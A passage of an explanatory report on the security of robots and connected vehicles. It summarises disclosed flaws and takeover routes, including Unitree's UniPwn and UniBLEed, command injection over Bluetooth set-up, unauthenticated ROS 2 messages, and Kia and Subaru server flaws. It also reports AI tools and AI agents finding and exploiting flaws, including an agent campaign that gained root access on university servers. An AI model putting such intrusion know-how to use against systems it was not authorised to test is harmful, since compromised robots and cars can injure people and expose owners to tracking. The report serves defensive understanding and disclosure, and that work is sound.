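# Securing AI in Robots and Vehicles, and the Risks of Robot Fleets

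## How does a computer fault in a robot become an injury?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and drives motors, brakes or other actuators. Examples include factory arms, delivery robots, humanoid robots, robotaxis (cars that carry passengers without a driver) and ordinary modern cars. Many of these machines now run embedded AI, a learned model that works in or for the machine and influences what it does. A software error in one of them can turn a wheel or swing an arm, whereas an error in a chatbot produces a bad sentence that a reader may ignore.

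*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) divides the history of these machines into four stages. The industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s followed fixed paths and could do so little that engineers could predict and test their behaviour. Developers then added learned components for perception, within an architecture that people still designed by hand. In the 2010s, systems learned to map sensor readings directly to actions, and since about 2020 developers have added large language and image models as planners. Each stage made the machines more flexible, and we can reasonably infer that each also made their behaviour harder to check in advance.

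### How many machines there are

The available robot counts measure different things. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, published two in September 2026. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* covers factory robots, and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* covers robots outside factories. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives a later estimate for humanoids from the market analyst Counterpoint Research. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) gives the size of the US robotaxi company's fleet. CampusIDNews' *Starship robots exit higher ed* repeats company figures for Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled robots deliver groceries and meals.

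| Machines | Number | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In operation worldwide, 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | Sold in 2025, sample of suppliers | International Federation of Robotics |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | Sold in 2025, same sample; 117,500 of them for transport and logistics | International Federation of Robotics |
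| Full-size humanoids (over 140 cm) | about 7,000 | Sold in 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Humanoids | over 38,000 | Shipped January to September 2026, analyst's estimate | Vedomosti |
| Waymo robotaxis | about 4,000 | Fleet in October 2026 | DiMauro |
| Starship delivery robots | 3,000 | Deployed by mid-2026, company figure | CampusIDNews |

These rows cannot be added together, because some count machines in use and others count a year's sales. The federation's service-robot figures come from 238 suppliers, and it advises against comparing one year's report with another's. The two humanoid rows cover different sets of robots, so they do not show a fivefold rise. The federation counted only tall robots for commercial work other than research and entertainment, while Counterpoint's total includes robots in schools, laboratories and amusement parks. The Waymo figure has some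 official support, as NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, listed 3,871 of the company's automated driving systems in a June recall. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

### The control chain

A delivery robot similar to Starship's is a knee-high box on wheels that carries groceries along a pavement at walking pace. When a customer places an order, the operator's servers send the robot a destination. Cameras and distance sensors measure the street. Perception software converts the measurements into a description that other programs can use, such as a kerb one metre ahead and a pedestrian four metres away, walking left. A planner picks a path and a speed. A controller translates the path into wheel speeds, compares the wheels' actual motion with the commanded motion, and corrects the difference many times a second. The motors turn, the robot moves, and the cycle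 repeats with new measurements of the street.

Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, describes a similar chain in humanoids, starting from the top layer. An agent layer selects the task, a skill layer opens the door or picks up the parcel, and a control layer runs the motors and keeps the robot upright. The agent layer sometimes runs on a server elsewhere in the building. Anyone who influences the agent layer can trigger a normal skill at the wrong moment, even when the lower layers are working correctly.

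A vision-language-action model, or VLA, combines several links of the chain. It takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Ma and colleagues name RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. VLAs are attractive because engineers don't have to program each task separately. But a VLA may not produce the list of objects that a separate perception program does, in which case a second program can't check that list before the robot moves, and an investigator can't read it after a crash.

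Suppose the delivery robot's perception software labels a crouching child as part of a parked scooter. The planner receives a description of a clear pavement and sets full speed, and the controller holds that speed. The robot hits the child even though every program after the perception software worked as designed.

Small errors can also grow. If the robot's estimate of its own heading is wrong by a constant 2 degrees, it drifts about 0.7 metres sideways over 20 metres of travel (20 × tan 2°), which is enough to put a wheel over the kerb on many pavements. The controller cannot correct the drift, because it steers by the same wrong estimate. Ma and colleagues argue that designers make this worse when the perception system passes on its conclusions without their uncertainty, because the planner then commits to a fast movement when it should slow down or look again.

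Ma and colleagues add that a command can make sense and still be physically dangerous to carry out. Robot arms given instructions such as "move quickly" have applied too much force or chosen unstable grips, damaging equipment and nearly injuring people. The same command can also have different results in different conditions, as when the delivery robot brakes on dry concrete and then on a wet slope with a full load. A series of safe steps can also add up to an unsafe route. A robot that edges aside for a pedestrian, then for a pram, then for a dog may end up in the road. Ma and colleagues sorted published attacks and failures but did not count accidents, so their survey is good evidence of how harm arises but not of how often.

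### Connections beyond the robot

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed data or commands into it. The delivery robot has many. The customer's phone app opens the lid. A technician can configure the robot over a local radio link from a few metres away, and a stranger at the same distance can try to do the same. The maker's cloud service assigns routes and collects video. Over-the-air updates, which the maker sends through a network to machines in use, can replace any program in the control chain. Remote staff can intervene from their screens. Suppliers wrote much of the operating system and the middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs.

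An attack can also come from the street. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *SoK* that humanoids work outside any secured perimeter, where anyone can walk up to them, and the same is true of a robot on a pavement. Researchers have misled a vehicle's vision software by putting a sticker on a stop sign, without touching the vehicle's network. Surve and colleagues narrowed 530 papers to 89 studies and found 39 distinct attacks in them, clustered where one part of a robot passes data to the next. Only a few of the studies followed an attack from one subsystem into another, and this gap matters because an injury usually comes several steps after the break-in.

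Remote staff can either assist a robot or steer it. In remote assistance, a person answers the robot's queries while its own software controls its movement. For example, the delivery robot stops before some roadworks and sends a picture, and an employee marks the left side as passable. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot directly. If the connection fails, an assisted robot waits for an answer, but a teleoperated robot is left without a driver in mid-movement. An intruder on the assistance channel can send a false answer, which the robot's software may still reject, while an intruder on the teleoperation channel can steer the robot. Teleoperation is especially common among humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics notes that most of their current uses are specialised and often need it.

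Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, which draws on an interview with Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET, argues that attackers rarely get in through the robot itself. It is easier for them to use stolen passwords or to attack the cloud service, the update channel or the console an operator uses to manage its fleet. ESET sells protection against such attacks, and the article's figures cover malicious add-ons for AI software in general, not robot break-ins. The economic reasoning is still sound, because an attacker who breaks into one robot controls only that robot, while one who breaks into a fleet console may reach them all. This is a form of what engineers call common-cause failure.

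### Safety and security

Safety deals with harm from faults and mistakes, while security deals with harm from an adversary. Two Waymo recalls in 2026 are purely safety cases, as neither notice describes an attacker. In May, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 automated driving systems whose software could slow a car and then drive it into standing water. The fault in the June recall could take a car into a closed motorway construction zone.

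Engineers have a mature discipline for such problems, functional safety, which aims to keep risk acceptable when components or software fail. One of its main tools is duplication. Suppose that the delivery robot has two distance sensors, and each gives false readings in one hour out of 10,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are wrong in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

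Multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities is valid only if the sensors fail independently. An intruder who controls the computer that receives both signals can falsify both at once. The chance of a double failure then equals the chance of the break-in, and adding a third sensor to the same computer would not lower it.

Error checks, too, are designed for accidental faults and can fail against a deliberate attack. A robot's messages often carry a checksum, a short number calculated from the content, so that the receiver can detect a message garbled by electrical noise. An attacker who alters a message can calculate a new checksum to match, so security engineers add a cryptographic code that depends on a secret key. An attacker can also choose when to cause a fault. A random sensor fault will most likely happen on an empty stretch of pavement, because the robot spends most of its time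 there, but an attacker can wait until the robot is near a school gate.

Safety and security sometimes conflict. An emergency stop that anyone can trigger makes a robot safer, but it also lets an attacker halt the robot. Security measures can also make a robot less safe. Underhill warns that many security tools for office computers are designed for machines that can tolerate scans, patches and delays. Restarting for an update is only an annoyance on a laptop, but it could leave a robot blocking traffic halfway across a junction.

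### What a compromised robot can do

Only some break-ins end in injury. The least noticeable result is spying. The delivery robot films streets and doorways and stores customers' addresses, and a humanoid in a hospital or a home records much more. Surve and colleagues say that network weaknesses in Pepper, a social robot with facial recognition, could expose that kind of data.

An intruder could also cut off service by locking the operator out or stopping the robots. Starship showed the effect of a sudden loss of service in 2026, when it withdrew 1,200 robots from 60 American campuses for business reasons. Wichita State University received written notice on a Tuesday, staff collected the robots the next morning, and dining services had to find other ways to deliver meals. If a hospital depends on robots to carry medicines, a sudden halt could hurt patients even if no robot touches them.

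Safety engineers are most concerned about faults that make a robot move wrongly. This can mean a collision, but Underhill's examples include robots that enter restricted areas, unlock doors or block emergency exits.

An intruder may also use a robot only to try to break into the company's other machines. The robot is a computer inside the building, connected to the company's wireless network, and it may hold stored passwords. The intruder can use it this way for months without making it move unusually, so an operator who watches only for erratic driving will miss the intrusion.

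### Delay, and the trouble with switching off

A correct command that arrives late can be a wrong one. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so during a delay of 250 milliseconds it travels

13.9 m/s × 0.25 s ≈ 3.5 m.

Suppose a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop just short of a pedestrian. If a quarter-second delay makes it start braking 3.5 metres late, it reaches the pedestrian at √(2 × 7 × 3.5) ≈ 7 metres per second, or about 25 km/h. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h covers only 0.4 metres in that time. An overloaded processor, a weak mobile signal or an intruder who floods the network with traffic can cause such a delay. The risk of delay is a strong reason to keep braking and balance on the machine itself. It also weighs heavily against teleoperation at road speeds, where video has to travel to the driver and commands have to travel back.

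Cutting the power is often the right remedy for a fault in a fenced-off factory arm, but it can endanger people in or near other machines. A legged robot stays upright only because its controller keeps adjusting its joints. Without power it falls, and a full-size humanoid may fall on the person who pressed the stop button. A car that stops suddenly in a live motorway lane exposes its passengers to the traffic behind. Engineers therefore define a minimal risk condition for automated vehicles, which is the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, such as a stop at the roadside. To reach it, the vehicle needs working steering, brakes and perception for some seconds after the fault, so those parts must be protected even from the failure that made the stop necessary.

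The delivery robot can respond by stopping if it is on the pavement, but in the middle of a crossing it should usually clear the road first. These places can be only a few metres apart, and the robot's software distinguishes them using a position estimate that the fault, or the intruder, may already have corrupted.

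## How do intruders take control of robots?

Most published robot break-ins rely on flaws that are also common in home routers and office printers. For example, a robot accepts commands without checking who sent them, or its maker stores the same secret key in every unit. The intruder usually aims for root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system. With root access to the computer that runs the motors, an intruder can rewrite the control software, including the checks that stop the robot before it hits someone.

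### The recurring flaws

Many robots have interfaces with no authentication, meaning they don't check who is giving an order. Universal Robots makes collaborative arms, which factories can place next to workers. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Claroty found that one service in the arms' software ran operating-system commands from anyone who could reach it over the network. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* reports that the flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. An attacker can reach the service only if the owner has switched it on. Company firewalls normally block access from the internet, so an attacker is more likely to come through an infected workstation on the same factory network.

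A password offers little protection if every robot has the same one. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, found that all Yarbo robot mowers, bladed machines that weigh over 200 pounds (about 90 kg), shared one root password. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, owners could not permanently change the password because each update restored the original.

Wireless set-up is another weak point. A robot often has no keyboard, so the owner sends it the Wi-Fi details from a phone over Bluetooth. During set-up the robot has to accept messages from an unfamiliar phone. If the maker leaves the Bluetooth channel open afterwards, or the robot acts on messages without checking them, a stranger within radio range can do what the owner can.

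Once inside the network, an intruder may find the robot's middleware unprotected. Many developers use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which normally passes messages through a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service). A program publishes data under a topic name, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives it, so engineers can add a camera program without rewriting the planner. By default, no program has to prove its identity, so an intruder's laptop can publish a movement command just as the planner does. Developers can add encryption and identity checks with a set of tools called SROS2, but earlier research cited in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) found architectural weaknesses in those tools too.

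The problem predates ROS 2. Warehouse robots from Mobile Industrial Robots exposed their internal ROS messages on every network connection, according to a 2020 entry in GCVE, a European catalogue of software flaws. The robots' own Wi-Fi also came with a default password that the maker printed in its manuals, according to another GCVE entry. Together, the two flaws let someone nearby take over the whole robot.

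*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a more recent case involving the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. In software version 1.1.7, the Go2 accepted program code through its messaging layer without a login and ran it with root access. In version 1.1.11, Laflamme reached the same component through data stored in the phone app. A maker that blocks only the reported route may leave the component exposed to others.

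Fixes are often slow even when the maker cooperates. Universal Robots released a patch, but it protects an arm only after its owner installs it. Yarbo at first told Makris that its remote access was a deliberate design decision. The company later fixed some faults in its app, but it had not patched the firmware, the software stored on the mower, when SlashGear reported the case.

### UniPwn: one set of keys for four models

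Unitree's robots are the most thoroughly studied, partly because independent researchers can afford them. The number of known flaws in them is therefore poor evidence that rival robots are safer.

Makris and a colleague, Kevin Finisterre, disclosed an attack they call UniPwn on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, with the firmware then in use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The robots accepted encrypted Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth, but Unitree had built the encryption keys into the firmware, and Makris had published them that July. Anyone in Bluetooth range who had the keys could pass as an authorised user. The robot then passed the Wi-Fi details to its operating system without checking them, so an attacker could hide commands in them that would run with root access, a type of flaw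 called command injection. Both dogs and humanoids were affected because Unitree derived all their firmware from one code base, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future". The announcement does not show which robots received which fixes. In May 2026 Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, ran commands of his choice on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi set-up (Posch, 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*). The robot may have been running old firmware, so the demonstration alone does not prove that the fixes failed.

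Makris and Finisterre also warned that an infected robot could find and infect others by itself. Their published attack only rebooted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum does not report any test of whether an infection could spread. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and, he says, ignored his attempts to warn them.

### UniBLEed: a cloud service that did not ask who owned the robot

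Olivier Laflamme, who had found the Go2 flaws, published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026 after about three months' work on the G1 EDU, the education and research version of the humanoid. He found two routes to root access on the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, and gives the affected range as firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on hardware revision 1.0. The official records instead cover all firmware up to 1.5.2.

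One route starts on the local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists three weaknesses: an open bridge to the robot's messaging layer, a secret key that any program on the robot could read, and a path traversal flaw in the file-upload function. The path traversal flaw let an attacker save a program outside the intended folder, in a location where the robot would run it.

The Bluetooth route is longer, and Unitree had built more protection into it. A G1 EDU would send its key to any nearby device, but in an encrypted form that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The service required a Unitree account, which anyone could create for free, but didn't check whether the account's owner also owned the robot. Laflamme could therefore get the key to someone else's robot, use it to log in over Bluetooth, and make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He then gained root access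 by exploiting a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold. To make that work reliably, he needed information about the robot's memory, which he got by reusing the network flaw.

This complexity affects how worried an owner should be. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack as highly complex and gives it a severity score of 7.7, while the simpler network attack scores 8.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) says the Bluetooth attack needs no credentials, but that was true only before Unitree repaired the cloud service.

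Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. It added the ownership check in July 2026, before publication, and paid Laflamme $5,000 (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The check protected every G1 EDU without any action by its owner. An attacker using the Bluetooth route now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The check does not block the network route, because that route never depended on the cloud service.

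Fixing the flaws inside the robot requires new firmware, and the evidence that this has been done is weaker. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any version was fixed. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published in December, Laflamme says that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked it himself. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect the ordinary G1 or other Unitree models.

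Laflamme showed, in a test on two G1 robots in the same room, that a compromised robot could infect another over Bluetooth. The cloud repair has since broken the attack sequence he used. No one yet knows how far an infection would spread through a warehouse, where robots move in and out of range and may run different firmware.

Laflamme says root access would let an intruder, among other things, spy through the camera and microphone and disable collision detection on a machine that he says weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Paganini quotes these as possibilities, and they are plausible because the compromised computer controls the motors.

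### How typical are these flaws?

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public catalogue of disclosed flaws on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed, or 79.1%, over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. These totals combine robots, drones and the AI software behind them, so 79.1% is not the share of robots that outsiders can break into.

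The database has 255 records of flaws specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have fixes that the maker never announced, but owners can't rely on undocumented fixes. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has proved those attacks.

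Disclosed flaws don't give a representative picture of all robots, because researchers choose machines they can buy and publish only when they find flaws. Some flaws also never receive an official number. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request numbers for the 38 flaws they found in 2026 because they doubt that the numbering system leads to repairs. The database's makers also have a commercial connection. The researchers behind a laboratory of VicOne, a security company, organise the related Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions.

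In 2017, researchers at the security firm IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 flaws. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) compares those results with the 38 flaws in three newer consumer robots. Both the 2017 robots and the newer ones had network services with no login, unencrypted communications, and firmware updates without a digital signature, so the robots could not verify that an update came from their maker.

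IOActive's comparison shows that makers still sell robots without protections that researchers were recommending nine years ago. The counts can't show whether robots have become less secure, because the two sets contain different products and the testers used different tools. IOActive adds that makers' responses to security reports have hardly improved. In 2017 four of six makers replied to its reports, and two of them promised fixes that never came. In 2026 Hypershell, which makes one of the three newer robots, declined to accept security reports. The complaint is fair to Hypershell, but Unitree's response to UniBLEed four months later shows that at least one maker has changed.

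### Do attackers still need to know about robots?

The 38 flaws come from the March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They gave an AI security tool called CAI the product name of each robot and no technical documents. CAI looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote trial attacks. Human operators guided it and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud service.

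| Robot | Flaws | What the team reached | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Root access to the mower, then a company server with 267 connected mowers | The team reports being able to send commands to any mower, but no test that moved a customer's machine |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Owners' data, support emails and a Bluetooth link with no login | Two flaws that the team found only by reading code |
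| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Commands for movement, water spray and factory reset, with no login | A leak of another company's product data, which appeared once and never again |

The physical risks are serious but partly hypothetical. The team calculated that an attacker up to 70 metres away might switch off the window cleaner's suction while it clings to the glass. That distance comes from a radio module's data sheet. The team also suspected that a number-handling error could reverse the exoskeleton's motor settings, but did not build a working attack to confirm it. IOActive less cautiously applies the 70-metre figure to the exoskeleton as well, although the study gives it only for the window cleaner.

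The study concludes that anyone with a modern AI tool can now do work that once required deep knowledge of robots. It can't establish that, because security specialists ran the tool, CAI. Testing the claim would require giving CAI to people with no security training and comparing them with a similar group working without CAI.

The time savings are also smaller than suggested by the study's abstract, which refers to flaws that would once have taken "months" to find. CAI assessed the three robots in about 7 hours, and the study estimates that experts would need 33, so CAI was about 4.7 times as fast. The researchers did not control these timings, and an independent human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours.

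Alias Robotics, the lead researchers' company, also has a commercial interest in the subject. It develops CAI and a defensive product for robots, and the study recommends more AI-based testing and defence. IOActive's review is not independent support for the March study, because the review's writer contributed to it. These connections are a reason to be more careful with the broad claims about who could have found the flaws, though they don't make the flaws less real.

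Some of these flaws can be found without any knowledge of robots. The mower had an open maintenance connection, and its maker's server still used the default administrator password. A general security tester would check for both, with or without AI. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, an independent engineer, accidentally gained access to 6,700 vacuums while using AI to build a remote control for his own DJI vacuum. UniBLEed is harder to reconcile with the claim that attackers no longer need expertise, because an experienced robot hacker needed months to combine its parts.

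A larger 2026 test on embedded devices still drew on human knowledge. The security company Forescout used a tool built around Anthropic's Claude models to look for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that devices use to communicate over networks. It confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026). The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took about 80, while manual code analysis in an earlier project took roughly nine months. Model use cost at most about $2,300.

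But Forescout's team had first written 32 search rules based on its earlier investigations, and the comparison leaves out the time it spent building the tool. After removing duplicates, the team had 312 suspected flaws, and only about a third of them were real. The tool rediscovered 33 of 82 known flaws and was weaker on logic and design errors than on memory errors. UniBLEed's missing ownership check was a logic error. AI models may be getting better at finding such errors. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December that Claude had found 11 of 21 known logic errors without hints, though the two results can't be compared directly because the test sets differ.

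Real attackers have started to use such tools against ordinary computers. In September 2026 Amazon discovered a campaign in which AI agents attacked universities in East Asia. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes how the agents found a previously unknown flaw in medical-imaging software, a path traversal flaw like the one in the G1 EDU. The 11 minutes covered only the step to writing files on the server, and the agents gained root access in a later session. They also spent 16 hours trying to take over a database and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server, but both attempts failed. The operator supplied the targets and later directed the agents to more machines, but did not have to choose every step.

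AI has therefore made it easier to search for flaws, and a capable attacker may no longer need to know much about robots. None of this shows that a complete beginner can reliably take control of a well-protected robot.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The Unitree takeovers described here were demonstrations by researchers. GCVE (2025) lists UniPwn's exploitation status as proof of concept in an entry last updated in October 2025. TechRadar reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of public exploitation of the Universal Robots flaw, although the story's headline was about malware.

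In the mower study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an outside computer had stayed connected to Hookii's message server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They did not establish who was using it. The user could have been an intruder, a business partner, or a developer with permission.

IOActive argues that a deliberate attack on a robot could kill someone, as an accident did at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, where a woman died when an industrial robot restarted. It cites no injury caused by a hacked robot. An investigator would need the robot's own records to tell an attack from a malfunction, and an intruder with root access may be able to alter or delete those records.

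## How are connected vehicles attacked?

Cars have many of the weaknesses that researchers found in robots, including default passwords and flawed Bluetooth software, but an intruder usually has to pass more barriers to control a car's movement. A modern car contains dozens of small computers. The entertainment unit runs the touchscreen and connects to phones. The mobile-data unit has its own SIM card and exchanges data with the carmaker's servers. Other computers, called controllers, operate the steering, brakes and engine.

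The controllers exchange short messages over a shared set of wires called a bus, where every computer receives what the others send. The most common type is the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. A basic CAN message is labeled with its subject, such as wheel speed, but, much like a default ROS 2 message, it carries no proof of who sent it. Many carmakers therefore split the wiring into several buses and connect them through a gateway, a computer that should pass on only the messages each side needs. For example, the gateway may send the car's speed to the music player so it can adjust the volume, but it should block any braking request from the music player.

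To steer a car remotely, an attacker must get past several protections. The attacker must first exploit a flaw in the entertainment or mobile-data unit and gain enough control of it to send their own messages. If the car has a gateway, it must forward those messages. The steering controller must then act on them, although many controllers ignore commands that make no sense at the current speed.

### The Jeep Cherokee and what changed afterwards

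Researchers had been injecting messages into cars' CAN buses since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need to be physically close to the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection using an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They took over its entertainment system from miles away while a Wired reporter drove it on a motorway. From there, they could send commands to the dashboard, steering, brakes and transmission (Fortune, 2015). The controllers still limited some commands, and at that stage the pair could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

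The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The flaw was in the radio software, not the brakes, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives the recall's official name as "Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities". Owners had to install the patch from a USB stick or visit a dealer. The mobile carrier, Sprint, also blocked the route the researchers had used, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*. This protected cars whose owners never installed the patch.

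Since then, many makers have added stronger gateways, and some protect important messages with cryptographic codes. Over-the-air updates have also made USB sticks largely unnecessary. But CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) reports that weak separation between networks keeps recurring. It describes a Swedish study of 413 vehicle software flaws disclosed from 2022 to 2024. The share in phone apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled in a decade. Cars may have become harder to attack directly, or researchers may prefer websites because testing them doesn't require buying a car, but the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

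At least one newer car had the same basic problem as the Jeep. In April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive showed an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf that began with a Bluetooth flaw in the entertainment unit and ended with control of the steering over the internet. AutoSpies' *Hackers Discover SEVERE Vulnerability With Nissan Leaf*, the source for this account, is a short second-hand summary and therefore weaker evidence than the Jeep researchers' own paper.

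### Commands sent through the maker's own servers

An intruder can bypass all the barriers inside the car by using the maker's servers. The car then receives a genuine command, such as "unlock", from a computer it is designed to accept commands from. The intruder can use only the functions the maker has built, but may be able to use them on every connected car the maker has sold.

In June 2024, security researcher Sam Curry and several colleagues found such a flaw in Kia's dealer system. Curry writes in *Hacking Kia* that an attacker who knew only a car's licence plate could take control of its remote functions in about 30 seconds. On many models the attacker could locate, unlock and start the car, and on some could also access its cameras. Cars were vulnerable even if their owners had never subscribed to the connected service. InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*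 overstates how many cars were affected, because Curry's list includes many older models on which none of these functions worked. Kia took about two months to fix the flaw and told the researchers that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

Curry's *Hacking Subaru* (January 2025) describes how he and Shubham Shah took over an employee's account on a Subaru website for employees and gained access to customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could unlock and start the cars and see a year of each car's movements, accurate to within 5 metres. When they unlocked a friend's car, with her permission, she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw the next day, but Curry notes that many employees need broad access for their ordinary work, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could still cause similar harm.

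The 2026 vehicle finding that exposed the most cars is again by Curry and Shah. Early in the year they reached the login servers of two carmakers that they agreed not to name. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* reports that the servers still had a default administrator password. The researchers could take over a customer's account, then unlock, start, stop and track the car, while the owner's app kept working normally. The flaws exposed cars in the United States at one company, and in the United States, Canada and Australia at the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*.

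Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık* explains that the researchers demonstrated the commands on a test car. The claim about all connected cars is a reasonable inference from what the servers controlled. Both companies fixed the flaws about two hours after the report, and owners did not have to update anything. El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط* adds that the access did not extend to steering, brakes or acceleration. The access could still have caused harm, because a stalker could use it to follow a victim, and a petrol engine started in a closed garage can fill the garage with carbon monoxide.

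Researchers also broke into cars directly in 2026. At Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that pays for new flaws, they demonstrated 76 flaws in three days and earned $1,047,000 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). The first day's targets included vehicle chargers and entertainment units from Tesla, Sony and Alpine (Help Net Security, *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive*, 2026). An attacker who compromises an entertainment unit must still get past other barriers to reach the brakes.

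In November, the security company PCA Cyber Security showed reporters how it could hack a Volkswagen ID.4. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* says the team tracked the car, recorded a conversation inside it and operated the heating, wipers and sunroof. An attacker would need to be within Bluetooth range and trick someone in the car into accepting a connection. Volkswagen took 18 months to start releasing updates, and says there was never any risk to customers' safety. The demonstration did not extend to the steering or brakes, but that claim goes too far, because a stranger's message on the screen or a sudden burst from the wipers could distract a driver.

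### Could a Chinese maker stop Norwegian buses?

Over-the-air updates give the maker a permanent connection to the vehicle. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested what this connection meant for its electric buses. It took a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL into a disused mine, where the rock blocked mobile signals. Bus-News reports that the project was called "Lion Cage".

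Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could connect to its bus through a Romanian SIM card to update software and run diagnostics. This connection also reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter does not report that anyone did this in the test, or that Yutong could steer the bus. The cameras had no internet connection and could not send pictures out. The VDL bus did not have this risk because it had no over-the-air updates, but it also could not receive security fixes remotely.

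Some newspapers claimed much more than Ruter did. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (electrive, 2025) corrects a German outlet's claim that the test had shown that China could remotely control 850 Norwegian buses.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power system. The approval rule also would not stop an intruder who took over the update system. Ruter says that experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and that its provider has fixed them.

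Ruter's remedy is fairly simple because all outside traffic to the bus's critical systems passes through one point. The operator can cut that connection, or hold back an update until its engineers have inspected it. Ruter expects this to become harder as makers connect more of a bus's systems to each other, so it is tightening its purchasing requirements now.

### False signals to the sensors

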